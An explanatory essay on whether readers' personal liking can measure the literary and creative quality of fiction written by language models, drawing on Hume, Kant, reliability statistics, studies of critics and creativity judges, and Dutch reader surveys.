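# Whether personal taste is a valid measure of creative quality in machine-generated fiction

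## What is the difference between liking a story and judging it good?

Machine-generated fiction is fiction that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes in response to a prompt. To evaluate these stories, researchers and AI companies mostly use pairwise comparison, in which a person or another model compares two texts and picks the better or the preferred one. They then combine the choices into a ranking. Whether that ranking measures quality depends on whether people who call a story good are doing more than saying they like it, which is a question in aesthetics, the branch of philosophy that deals with beauty and art.

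Here, personal taste means how much one reader enjoys or is drawn to a story, whatever its merits. Literary quality means how good the story is as fiction, understood as something a reader can be wrong about, if such a thing exists. Creative quality means literary quality with originality included.

Ordinary talk seems to distinguish liking a story from judging it good. A reader who says of a war novel, "it is good but not for me," assumes that a book can be good without her enjoying it. Someone who says "I love it though it is bad" enjoys a book that he ranks low by a standard he himself accepts. Patti Williams, who studies consumers, told Knowledge at Wharton that her business students could not stop watching *Emily in Paris*, a television series they considered terrible. Her fellow researcher Bhattacharjee said in an account from the University of Colorado Boulder that people who want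 entertainment may pick the worst option on a list because it is bad, since the worst is more likely than the best to be funny or absurd.

Neither remark proves that quality exists apart from liking. "Good but not for me" may mean only that plenty of other people like the book. "I love it though it is bad" may mean that the speaker's friends would think less of him for loving it. Goffin and Cova (2019) provide some support for this second reading in *An empirical investigation of guilty pleasures*, where they tentatively conclude from three studies that guilty pleasures have more to do with personal norms and social expectations than with aesthetic norms. On either reading, the remarks raise a practical problem for pairwise comparison, because a reader who loves a bad story and a reader who admires a good one can make the same choice.

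### Three meanings of taste

Part of the difficulty is that "taste" has at least three meanings. It can mean what one person happens to enjoy, or what a group enjoys, as when a publisher talks about the taste of romance readers. It can also mean a trained ability to tell good work from bad, which some people have more of than others.

*De gustibus est disputandum* (Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, 2022) surveyed 241 people in the United States, and 93% said they had at some point thought or said that one person had better taste than another. When asked what they meant by good taste, 25.0% answered, in effect, that a person with good taste "likes what I like". Another 14.7% appealed to what most people share or approve, or to what has stood the test of time, and 25.9% described discernment, the ability to distinguish good art from bad. Only three respondents defined good taste as agreement with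 experts. Older respondents leaned towards discernment and younger ones towards "likes what I like".

Asking whether personal taste is a valid measure of creative quality means asking whether a reader's private liking can stand in for what trained discernment, if it exists, would detect. A preference poll adds up many private likings, but the total still measures liking, and treating it as a finding about the stories requires a further argument. Trained discernment can't be taken for granted either, since the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that what passes for good taste usually coincides with the taste of the dominant class.

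### Hume on whose liking counts

David Hume opened *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with the strongest case for private liking. An opinion refers to a fact outside the mind, so if a thousand people hold different opinions on one subject, only one can be true. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel differently about the same poem and all be right. On this account, beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating it, and looking for the real beauty makes as little sense as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter.

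Hume agreed that judgments of beauty rest on feeling, but he denied that all tastes are therefore equal. He thought it as absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, with Milton as to call a molehill as high as Teneriffe. But he noticed that treating tastes as equal seems reasonable when two works are close in merit, and absurd only when they are far apart. This matters for experiments that compare pairs of texts, because two competent stories on the same theme may well be close enough in merit for tastes to seem equal.

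If beauty is not in the object, something else must separate better judges from worse. Hume proposed that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please, and that people vary in how well they detect them. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a highly regarded barrel. One says it is good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, but he notices iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

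The kinsmen reported different flavours, and both were right. The people who laughed at them agreed with each other but had missed something real. Hume added that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel and found the key, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. In writing, he thought, general rules of art serve as proof, as the key did. A good critic gets a doubter to accept a principle from works he already admires, then shows him the same principle in a passage where he had felt nothing. The rules come from experience of what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and pleasure can overrule them. Hume argued that the supposed faults of the Italian poet Ariosto would not be faults if they turned out to be what pleases readers.

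So liking remains the raw material of the standard. What Hume adds is a set of conditions on who does the liking and how. The reader needs a calm mind and full attention, and must go through the work more than once, because a first reading comes in "a flutter or hurry of thought" and because some florid writing pleases at first and soon palls. The reader also needs five qualities:

- strong sense, to grasp how the parts serve the purpose of the whole
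- delicacy, to notice small ingredients in a mixture
- practice in the particular art
- comparison between works of different merit, without which trivial charms look like excellence
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship or enmity towards the author

In his view, few people have all five, and the joint verdict of those who do is the standard of taste. A stranger who reads two stories once on a website and clicks on one meets few of these conditions.

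Hume accepted that even qualified judges can differ without any of them being at fault. Preferences change with age, so a reader may favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. They also vary with temperament, since some readers prefer concise prose and others a rich style. Culture matters too, because audiences warm more easily to manners like their own than to ancient princesses who fetch water from the spring. Hume wrote that we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, and that such preferences "can never reasonably be the object of dispute". A critic goes wrong only by condemning every kind of writing except their favourite. On this view, a reader can reasonably call a story "good but not for me", recognising its merit and attributing the mismatch to temperament.

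Scholars dispute how much disagreement this allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes some interpreters who take the true judges to be ideal figures who never disagree, and others who take them to be real people with unavoidable leanings. More recently, *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict is a standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because they converge.

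The best-known objection is that the scheme is circular. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's statement of it: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Kivy replied that, of these qualities, only practice and comparison require us to know the good works beforehand. We can check whether people have good sense or are free from prejudice by watching them reason about other things, and he hoped to infer delicacy of taste from general emotional sensitivity. Windsor reasonably doubts that last step, since a person who feels life's upsets keenly may still be a careless reader. Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only our ability to identify true judges and leaves open whether they exist, though he granted that a standard nobody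 can find is of no practical use. James Noxon thought the circle harmless because devoted people do preserve great works, and people do become known as connoisseurs by appreciating them. Even if that history is accurate, it does not justify putting one person's taste above another's.

Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Some works have pleased very different audiences for centuries, and we can identify them without first deciding who the good critics are. We then draw rules from those works and use the rules to see which critics notice what others miss. For example, a critic might point out a disproportionately large hand in Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* that you had not noticed. After enough such cases, you have grounds to trust that critic's eye.

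This does break the logical circle, but the test of time is unreliable. Windsor concedes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and stayed there until the early twentieth. A harder objection to answer is that explaining why these five qualities, and not others, make a good judge already looks like making a judgement of value. Windsor mentions dance music that people may appreciate best when intoxicated, and so when they lack strong sense, one of the five qualities. The test of time also can't yet be applied to fiction by current language models, because none of it has been around long enough.

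### Kant and the demand for agreement

Hume separated better readers from worse ones, whereas Immanuel Kant, in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, a part of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), separated two kinds of claim that any reader can make, that something is agreeable and that it is beautiful. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him. Kant thought it would be laughable to defend a poem in the same way, as "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls a poem beautiful is speaking for everyone.

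Someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that others ought to agree, not predicting from past agreement that they will, and if they don't, he finds their taste wanting. Kant derived this demand from the kind of pleasure involved. If someone asks me whether a palace is beautiful, I may answer that I dislike things made for show, or that the rich built it with other people's sweat. Both answers may be fair, but neither addresses the question, which is whether the sight of it pleases me when I set aside everything I want or need. If my pleasure really depends on no private interest, I have no reason to regard it as mine alone, so I expect it of everyone. Kant admitted that people often mistake a personal attraction for this disinterested pleasure.

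For Kant, therefore, the number of people who like something does not settle whether it is beautiful. He observed that people often agree widely about what is agreeable and often reject one another's claims about beauty, but he did not think that agreement made the agreeable beautiful or that rejection refuted a claim to beauty. In his example, we say that a host who entertains all his guests well "has taste", but the host relies on rules about what people tend to like, and those rules hold only generally. A preference poll is a way of finding such rules, so it can help someone please an audience.

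Kant's account of taste is hard to apply to fiction. He called a taste barbaric if it needs charm and emotion to be satisfied, whereas Hume held that the purpose of poetry is to please through the passions and the imagination. Most readers of novels would agree with Hume, and it would be strange for a test to penalise a story for moving them. Kant also insisted that the pleasure must be the judge's own, since no rule or argument can compel anyone to find a thing beautiful. A reader who felt nothing herself and calls a novel good because critics admire it has not made a judgement of taste in Kant's sense.

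### If every verdict only reports a liking

Subjectivists disagree with both philosophers. They hold that a verdict on art only reports the speaker's liking, so "This story is good" means "I like this story" and is true whenever the speaker is sincere. A. J. Ayer held a related but more radical view. *Moral Positivism and Moral Aestheticism* (1938) quotes him as saying that moral judgements are "pure expressions of feeling", which are neither true nor false, and that aesthetic terms work in exactly the same way. On his account, a critic who praises a novel is expressing a feeling rather than describing the book.

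Subjectivism is attractive because it needs no rare judges or special kind of pleasure, and if it were true, we would expect endless disagreement about books. It would also simplify testing machine-written fiction. If there is nothing to measure beyond liking, a poll of what people like measures everything there is, and testers only have to decide whom to poll.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Hume raises the difficulty that a bare report of pleasure doesn't indicate whether the work can please anyone else, and so doesn't recommend it. A subjectivist can answer that a recommendation adds a prediction that others will probably like the work too. That explains many reviews, but not the critic who calls a book excellent and expects most people to dislike it. Ayer's version of subjectivism handles this case better than the simple version, because expressing approval can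 include a wish that others would share it. But a subjectivist who appeals to that wish has accepted something like Kant's demand that others agree, without Kant's reasons for thinking that anyone has to meet it.

Hume and Kant both believed that common sense at least partly supported their views, which is an empirical claim. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola et al., 2019) tested it with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each participant described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting a person who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two must be correct and the other not. Another 41% said both were correct, and 52% said neither was, because it made no sense to talk of correctness here. The share who said only one was correct rose to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, compared with 4.8% in Europe, but this answer was the least popular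 in every region.

This is strong evidence about what people say when asked for their theory of beauty, but weaker evidence about how they behave, since 93% of the Americans whom Bonard and colleagues surveyed had ranked one person's taste above another's. Participants also didn't have to compare an Ogilby with a Milton, the case on which Hume rested his argument. They considered one thing they loved and one person who disagreed about it, which makes tolerance easy. And most people could be wrong about the nature of beauty, in either direction. Still, the study does rule out any quick appeal to "what everyone knows" against the subjectivist.

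### Validity, reliability and kappa

In test design, a measure is valid if it captures what it is said to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge applies it. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Two judges who always choose the longer of two stories will agree on every pair, today and next month, but if length has nothing to do with quality, their verdicts don't measure quality. The crowd that mocked Sancho's kinsmen also agreed with one another, and only the key at the bottom of the barrel showed that they were wrong.

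Checking validity therefore requires evidence about quality that, like the key, does not come from the measure itself. The positions above differ on whether such evidence exists. A subjectivist holds that quality is nothing more than liking, so a well-run poll of liking is valid by definition. A follower of Hume would compare the poll with the verdicts of qualified judges, and would worry about how to pick them. A Kantian would say that no amount of actual agreement is enough, because judging a story good means claiming that others ought to agree, whether or not they do.

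Reliability is easier to put a number on. The usual figure for agreement between two judges is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges read 100 pairs of stories, and each picks the first text half the time and the second half the time. If they chose at random, both would pick the first text in about 25 pairs and both would pick the second in another 25, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they actually agree on 54 pairs, kappa is (0.54 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.08. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at complete agreement, so 0.08 means almost no agreement beyond chance. By comparison, two researchers in the study by Bonard and colleagues reached kappas of 0.64 for good taste and 0.70 for bad when they independently sorted the public's definitions of taste into categories.

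Judges with a kappa of only 0.08 may still detect a difference in quality. Suppose that one story in each pair really is better, that it comes first as often as second, and that each of two judges picks it 64 times in 100, with errors independent of the other's. In 100 pairs, they will both be right about 41 times and both wrong about 13 times. That is 54 agreements, which gives a kappa of 0.08. A majority vote among twenty-five such judges would find the better story more than nine times in ten. This is the best argument for large panels of untrained readers. But the arithmetic is the same if the judges are faintly detecting length, or a happy ending. If it is length, a big enough panel will pick the longer story almost every time, and its verdicts will be highly repeatable but no more valid.

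Careful readers can also produce low agreement. Suppose half the judges are Hume's twenty-year-olds, who prefer Ovid, and half are his fifty-year-olds, who prefer Tacitus, and the two groups make opposite choices on every pair of stories. Two judges drawn at random will agree half the time, for an expected kappa of zero, even though each judge is perfectly consistent. A researcher couldn't tell this panel from one that tossed coins by kappa alone, and would have to show the same judges the same pairs again some weeks later. Readers with settled tastes would repeat their choices far more often than coin-tossers would.

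## How do professional judges keep their own liking out of the verdict?

Readers can disagree about fiction because their tastes are settled but different, so professional judges have a reason to keep their own taste in check. To learn how critics do this, the sociologist Phillipa Chong interviewed reviewers from major American newspapers. *Legitimate judgment in art, the scientific world reversed?* (2013) draws on 30 of these interviews, including some with reviewers from The New York Times and The Washington Post, and her later book, *Inside the Critics' Circle* (2020), draws on interviews with 40 critics. Chong found that critics accept subjectivity as part of judging art, though people usually treat it as an obstacle to objective knowledge, and that they try to make their judgments more objective through strategies she calls maintaining critical distance.

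### Reading a novel twice

In an *Author Interview* with the LSE Review of Books, Chong (2020) said that many critics read a novel twice, first as any reader would, which one critic called a "civilian" reading, and then to analyse it. When they write the review, they feel obliged to support their verdict with conventional criteria and representative excerpts.

On a second reading, the critic can look for the source of her reaction. If the middle of a novel bored her and she finds three chapters there that repeat one quarrel, she can quote them and let her readers decide whether they would be bored too. If she finds nothing, she may have been tired, or she may dislike the novel's subject. Her judgement still starts with whether she liked the book, but she has to find support for it in the text before she publishes it.

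Critics think amateurs don't connect their reactions to specific features of the book. In *Everyone Can Be a Book Reviewer. Should They Be?*, Chong quotes one who complained that people on Amazon review a novel as if it were a pair of Nikes, reporting that it was too long and that they "got really sleepy halfway through". The customer presumably did get sleepy, but didn't say what in the book caused it.

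These precautions don't produce agreement. Every critic Chong interviewed had reached a carefully considered verdict that other critics publicly contradicted. One had written a scathing review of a novel that went on to win the Booker Prize. Another had praised a book that other reviewers loathed so thoroughly that the memory still embarrassed him more than ten years later. Many critics stayed sure of their own assessments anyway. The interviews show that each critic had been contradicted at least once, but not how often. A critic who had reviewed 200 novels and clashed with colleagues over five of them would count the same as one who had clashed over a hundred.

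A printed review is also an imperfect record of what the critic thought. Many reviewers are novelists whose own books may later be reviewed. One told Chong that if a novelist you have panned ever sits on a prize jury, "they're not going to vote for your ass." Most of the critics she interviewed therefore preferred to mute their criticism. Some filled the space with plot summary or the author's career, and some stressed what other readers might appreciate in a book they had not enjoyed. Part of the motive for that last habit is to avoid revenge, so it is not a clean separation of liking from quality. Guan (2022) adds in *Pulling Punches*, an essay on Chong's book, that critics save their harsh verdicts for celebrated authors who can withstand a bad review. Anyone checking a preference poll against reviews should therefore give little weight to a polite review of a first novel, and rather more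 to a hostile one.

### The Booker Prize and "readability"

Unlike newspaper critics, a prize jury has to settle on a winner. In 2011, the judges of the Booker Prize, Britain's best-known award for fiction, fell into a public quarrel over how much enjoyment should count. Their chair, Stella Rimington, a thriller writer and former head of the security service MI5, said they had looked for readable and enjoyable books. Another judge, the former politician Chris Mullin, said a novel had to zip along. Andrew Motion, who had chaired the jury the year before, objected that such remarks falsely divided readable books from serious ones. A group of writers and publishing professionals then announced a rival award, which became the Folio Prize, saying the Booker now put readability ahead of artistic achievement.

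The two sides may have disagreed less than they seemed to. A juror who wants a novel to zip along could mean that a dull novel fails at something fiction ought to do, in which case readability is part of literary quality. Or he could mean that the public should enjoy the winner, in which case he is predicting other people's liking. Mullin's remark fits both. The jury's choice of winner doesn't show which standard it used. It chose Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending*, a short book by an admired literary novelist who had been a finalist three times before. Rimington praised it as readable and worth rereading, because a first reading misses a good deal. A jury could have picked it for enjoyment alone or for art alone. A better test would be a book on which the two standards conflict, and the jury's critics thought it had left some off the shortlist, such as Alan Hollinghurst's *The Stranger's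 Child*.

### Measuring creativity by agreement

Psychologists who study creativity can have many people judge the same works without consulting one another, which newspapers and juries can't do. Teresa Amabile set out a method for this in 1982, the Consensual Assessment Technique. Earlier researchers had often given judges a definition of creativity or trained them to agree, so the results partly reflected the researcher's own idea of creativity. Amabile left the definition to the judges. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, quote her rule that a product is creative insofar as "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is. By appropriate observers she meant people who know the field.

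Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, list the requirements:

- The judges have experience of the field, in roughly equal amounts.
- They work alone, with no training and no criteria from the researcher.
- They rate the works against one another, not against the masterpieces of the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
- When the task is new, they also rate the technical merit of each work and, where it makes sense, its aesthetic appeal.

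The random order guards against false agreement. If all the judges read 200 stories in the same sequence, they might all mark down the last fifty out of fatigue and appear to share a standard.

Judges rate a work's creativity separately from its appeal and technical quality, so researchers can check whether liking has influenced the creativity scores. Hennessey and colleagues worry that judges might call a work creative merely because they like it or because it is well made. If they did, the scores for creativity and appeal would rise and fall together from one work to the next. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that vary together, and hope to find creativity in a different group from appeal and technical quality.

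In Amabile's main task, people had about fifteen minutes to make a "silly" collage out of coloured paper. Ratings of creativity correlated closely with ratings of novelty, but usually not significantly with ratings of technical merit. Amabile concluded that judges could distinguish creativity from both technical merit and aesthetic appeal. The evidence on appeal is weaker, since Hennessey and colleagues report the collage result for technical merit but not for appeal. They also concede that in some fields it may be hard to get creativity ratings that don't closely follow ratings of technical merit or appeal, and they ask only for proof that judges can separate creativity from these qualities in at least some cases.

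That is a low bar for fiction. A collage can be original but badly glued, and anyone can see both. In a story, a fresh idea may come across only if the prose is good enough, so judges will find it harder to credit one without the other. If creativity and liking scores diverge, the test can show that a panel kept the two separate, but a strong correlation doesn't show that it failed to, because a judge may like a story for being creative. Researchers also often skip the test. Cseh and Jeffries found that some ask for the extra ratings only the first time they use a task, and that others measure creativity alone.

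Good intentions don't reliably keep irrelevant facts out of a verdict. Hennessey had undergraduates rate collages by children and adults, giving some the artists' true ages, others false ages, and the rest no ages. Those who had any age information, true or false, gave higher ratings than those who had none. Six of the 33 judges said they had taken age into account, and two more said they had fought the temptation.

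Hennessey and colleagues treat agreement between appropriate judges as proof of validity by definition, so a mistake that all the judges shared would still count as valid. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) say in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that high agreement shows there was something to rate, but that experts could still share inappropriate standards or a biased agenda.

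### Do untrained readers reach the same verdicts?

Kaufman and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could replace scarce experts with students. They asked 205 college students to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku on a science fiction theme, in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. A year later, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) reported the same comparison for short stories. Students had also written these in ten minutes, under the title "2305" or "Execution". The ten experts this time were published writers, five with master's degrees in creative writing and three with doctorates in English.

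In the table, reliability means how closely a panel's average rating would match that of another panel of the same size and kind. Correlation means how closely two panels' ratings rise and fall together, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ten experts | .83 | .92 |
| Reliability of the full student panel | .94 | .93 |
| Reliability of ten students | .58 | .53 |
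| Correlation between experts and the full student panel | .22 | .71 |

The students look as reliable as the experts only because there were so many of them. The standard formula makes this plain. If any two judges correlate at r on average, a panel of n judges has

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Working backwards from the story ratings gives an average correlation of about .55 between any two writers and about .10 between any two students. A hundred students together can make up for their low agreement, just as twenty-five weak judges could in the earlier example of paired stories.

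But adding more students wouldn't make them agree with the experts. Statisticians estimate what the correlation between two panels would be without random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the panels' reliabilities. This raises the correlation from .71 to about .77 for the stories, but from .22 to only about .24 for the poems. With unlimited students, the students' ranking of the poems would have been stable, but the poets would still have disagreed with most of it.

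Kaufman and colleagues compare the students' ratings to the People's Choice Awards, which may predict what the public enjoys better than a jury of professionals can. It is reasonable to guess from this that the students were rating how much they liked the poems, but the instructions asked them to use their "expert sense" of which poems were more creative and did not mention enjoyment. People asked to "choose the more creative story" in an online survey may likewise report which story they like more.

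Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students matched experts better on stories than on poems because more students have experience reading fiction. That would make polls about stories more trustworthy. But they also say that experts and novices are likely to agree more when the works range from very bad to very good. Stories that untrained writers produce in ten minutes probably differ in ways that anyone can notice, while two polished stories from recent language models may differ much less in competence. Student readers would probably match experts less well on such a pair, though the experiment doesn't show how much less.

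Readers with some relevant experience can rate stories much as professional writers do. For *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues gave the same stories to 41 such readers: working English teachers, students preparing to teach English or elementary school, and students involved in creativity research. Their average ratings correlated with the writers' at .89. When the researchers drew ten of the original novices at random, a hundred times, the correlation with the writers averaged .56 and ranged from .22 to .76. The results of a study with ten untrained readers can therefore depend heavily on which ten it recruits. The paper also describes earlier work that found a similar pattern for film. Critics' ratings correlated at .72 with those of Internet Movie Database users, who are mostly keen amateurs, and at .43 with those of students.

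### Expert judgement as a skill

The ten writers may have agreed because they had learned either to see more in a story or to like the same things. Michael Clune, a professor of literature, defends the first view in *A Defense of Judgment* (2021). According to the Chicago Review, he argues that someone who makes an aesthetic judgement claims that a work "has value, not just for me but for everyone". Professors make that claim whenever they put one novel on a syllabus and leave another off. Yet Clune says many of them also hold that all judgements of artistic value are equal, and he thinks the two positions contradict each other. If a judgement is only a preference, a teacher has no grounds for telling a student that *Madame Bovary* deserves more of her time than the reality show *The Apprentice*. Works can then be ranked only by popularity, which leaves the decision to the market.

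Clune bases the authority he wants to give critics on Hume's account of the practised judge. According to PopMatters' review *Judge – or Let the Market Be the Judge*, he holds that judgement rests on experience rather than fundamental principles or rules, and that people become experts by practising. On this view, experts earn our trust by pointing out features of a work that we can't yet see. Clune also draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but can't fully state. If he is right, this would explain why Amabile's judges can agree without a definition, and it would be a reason not to replace them with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria.

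The *Chicago Review*'s critic accepts Clune's distinction between liking a book and judging it good. Without it, a reader could never come to appreciate a book she didn't already like, and she would have to like everything she thought good. But the critic doubts that literature professors are the experts Clune needs, since most of them interpret texts or study their history, which is a different job from deciding what is worth reading. The critic also points out that trained readers are badly placed to see merit in work that breaks with their training, as T. S. Eliot's early poems broke with the taste of their time. This is a serious problem for any expert measure of creative quality, which includes originality, because a panel's shared training may make it mark down the most original story in a batch.

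Someone can also believe that judging is a skill without treating professional judges' verdicts as authoritative. *Teaching the Art of Judgment*, for example, aims to improve students' own ability to judge by having them state and examine the reasons for preferences they already have, rather than giving them verdicts to accept.

### Bourdieu's objection

Pierre Bourdieu would have said that the writers had learned to like the same things. In *Distinction* (1979), which drew on his surveys in France in the 1960s, he argued that people with the most cultural capital, such as education and manner of speech, define good taste for everyone else. People at the bottom accept this ranking, even though it puts their own taste last. Children absorb the preferences of their class so early that these later feel natural. Working-class people tended to want art to do something, such as entertain, while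 people from higher classes had learned to contemplate it.

If this is correct, a critic who reads a novel a second time only replaces her ordinary liking with a more prestigious one that she picked up at university. Bourdieu would predict agreement between ten writers, eight of whom hold graduate degrees in writing or English. Some of the talk that Chong recorded also fits his account. Guan quotes Chong's critics dismissing the people who post reader reviews on Goodreads as "just a bunch of moms", which describes the reviewers' social position rather than their reviews.

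Guan thinks Bourdieu's model fits American critics only in part. They pose as connoisseurs when they compare themselves with amateurs, but claim to speak for the general reader when they compare themselves with academics. One woman who had reviewed for the most influential newspapers for decades found the idea of being called a tastemaker laughable. Guan attributes this to the lack of a national system of cultural education like France's, and to a public that believes in "to each their own". But his point is about how much power critics have, and a critic without influence may still have the tastes of her class.

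Clune agrees that expensive schooling gives some people a better chance to appreciate art, and he concludes that schools should teach everyone to do it. This makes sense only if taste is a skill. If good taste only marked social rank, it would become worthless once everybody had it, whereas a skill such as reading music stays just as useful when it is common. Violin lessons also go mostly to children whose parents can pay for them, but that doesn't make playing in tune a middle-class prejudice. So Bourdieu's surveys can show who has a given taste, but they don't rule out that the taste detects something real in the art. Clune still has to argue that it does, and the *Chicago Review*'s critic finds his argument thin because he never explains how the best critics escape their own prejudices.

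That critic says we should believe critics because "they have given us something that we can effectively test against ourselves", and not because of their standing. If someone points to the rhythm of a paragraph's last sentence, a reader who didn't see why the paragraph was good can look again. She may then hear the rhythm for herself, which she couldn't do just by deferring to a critic.

One experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether judges see quality for themselves or defer to experts. As Hennessey and colleagues describe it, Dollinger and Shafran showed non-expert judges sixteen drawings together with the ratings that experts had given them. The judges then rated a new set of drawings, and their scores correlated with the experts' at .91. Clune could say that the judges had quickly learned to see quality, while Bourdieu could say that they had learned the experts' conventions. The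 ratings would look the same either way, so it would help to know whether the judges could afterwards explain a high score by pointing to something in the drawing.

The professional practices probably work fairly well at keeping one person's private liking out of the verdict. A critic who must find a passage to support each complaint will drop some of them, and when ten people judge independently, their quirks largely cancel out, but the tastes they share remain. In one of Amabile's early studies, which Kaufman and colleagues describe, artists and art teachers rated the same children's collages, and the two groups' ratings correlated at only .65, although both groups had trained in art. Some of that gap is random error, but some of it may come from what each profession has taught its members to like. Researchers could begin to find out by asking expert readers both how creative each story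 is and how much they enjoyed it. The studies of poems and stories asked them only about creativity.

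## Do ordinary readers distinguish what they enjoy from what is good?

In 2013, the Dutch National Reader Survey asked members of the public how good the novels they had read were and, as a separate question, how literary they were. Almost 13,800 people completed it, according to *A literary rat race* (van Dalen-Oskam, 2016) and *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (van Dalen-Oskam, 2023). The survey covered 401 novels, mostly those that Dutch people had bought or borrowed most in the previous three years. They included thrillers and romances as well as literary novels.

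Participants saw only each novel's author and title. They ticked the novels they had read and rated up to seven at a time on two seven-point scales, one from "very bad" to "very good" and the other from "definitely not literary" to "highly literary". The researchers left "literary" undefined because they wanted to learn what readers meant by it. Volunteers who read fiction averaged 28.5 books a year, and more than 70% of all participants had been through higher education.

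The survey asked readers to rate how good and how literary books were, but neither question mentioned enjoyment. A reader who calls a thriller "very good" may mean that she couldn't put it down or that it is well made, and either meaning fits a question about her personal opinion. Van Dalen-Oskam calls the second scale "literary quality", but a book can be literary and bad, so "literariness" is a safer name. The survey can therefore show whether readers distinguish "good" from "literary", which is close to distinguishing enjoyment from quality but not the same.

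### Good books and literary books

Readers did separate the two. These are the average scores for each kind of novel:

| | Number of novels | How good | How literary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary novels | 147 | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Suspense | 186 | 5.66 | 3.94 |
| Romance | 41 | 5.27 | 2.95 |
| Other | 27 | 5.59 | 4.07 |

Readers rated literary novels only about half a point higher than romances for how good they were, but two and a half points higher for literariness. They rated Lee Child's thriller *61 Hours* about as good as Umberto Eco's *The Prague Cemetery* (5.9 and 5.8) but far less literary (3.2 and 6.2). Every thriller and romance on the list scored higher for how good it was than for literariness, including Sophie Kinsella's romance *I've Got Your Number* (5.5 and 2.4). A few literary novels scored clearly higher for literariness, such as Marente de Moor's *De Nederlandse maagd* (5.2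 and 5.9). *Fifty Shades of Grey* came last on both scales (3.5 and 2.1).

The quality scores are bunched together partly because people rated novels they had chosen to read. Romances got their scores mostly from romance readers. Van Dalen-Oskam concedes that the list had too few bad books to show what separates them from good ones.

Star ratings on Goodreads have the same weakness. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 ratings of 49,674 books. Differences between readers accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and differences between books for about 3.5%. They conclude that a stranger's opinion does not help you find a book you will enjoy.

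The 30% is less alarming than it looks because it measures how generously each reader rates books. If one person gives every book five stars and another gives every book three, they differ only in generosity. A pairwise comparison removes this difference because even a generous reader has to pick one of the two texts. But books would still account for only about 5% of the remaining variation.

The 3.5% also means that two readers' ratings of the same book correlate at only about .035. By the standard formula for a panel's reliability, the average rating from ten readers would have a reliability of about .27, and the average from a hundred about .79. Among users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the books' share rose to 7.7%. Practice seems to bring readers' ratings closer together, as it did with Kaufman and colleagues' short stories, though not very close.

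### What readers meant by "literary"

Nearly 12,000 participants in the Dutch survey explained one of their scores for literariness. They tended to justify high scores by mentioning style, structure and language, and low scores by saying what the book lacked, often depth, or simply naming its genre. They also used words such as "funny", "entertaining" and "easy" more often when explaining low scores. One wrote that a novel "was so easy to read that it could hardly be literature".

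Van Dalen-Oskam concludes that Dutch readers linked literariness above all to difficulty. The psychologist Victor Nell had noticed something similar among people, mostly in South Africa, who read at least a book a week. According to Riddell and van Dalen-Oskam's *Readers and their roles* (2018), these readers tended to assume that difficult books had literary value and that enjoyable ones were of low quality. Readers who follow that rule do separate enjoyment from merit, but they count enjoyment against a book, so they would mark down a novel that was both gripping and well made.

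The survey invited participants to rate books they had not read but had an opinion about, and 4,310 of them did so for *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Non-readers gave the most literary novels about the same literariness scores as readers did, or slightly higher ones, but they usually gave the least literary novels lower scores. They knew the books by reputation, so their scores can't have reflected enjoyment of reading them, and few can have reflected much about the prose.

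### Genre and the author's gender

Men wrote all ten of the novels with the highest literariness scores, and women wrote all ten with the lowest. The highest-placed woman, Nicole Krauss, came 32nd with *Great House*. Genre explains part of this, since women wrote nearly all the romances. But *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test with Short Anonymized Novel Fragments* (van Cranenburgh and Koolen, 2020) reports that readers also scored literary novels by women about half a point lower on average than those by men. Thrillers by women and men scored equally.

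Corina Koolen, who studied the gender gap for her doctorate, tested whether a woman's name alone lowers the score. As van Dalen-Oskam describes the experiment, 600 people read the same short passage, which Koolen presented as part of a first novel. She told a third of them that the author was a man and a third that the author was a woman, and didn't tell the rest the author's gender. She expected the passage to score lower when readers thought a woman had written it, but it did not. Koolen suggested that readers may be responding to established reputations, more of which belong to men, rather than assuming that women write worse. This would fit the result, because a first-time author has no reputation yet. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because it used only one passage.

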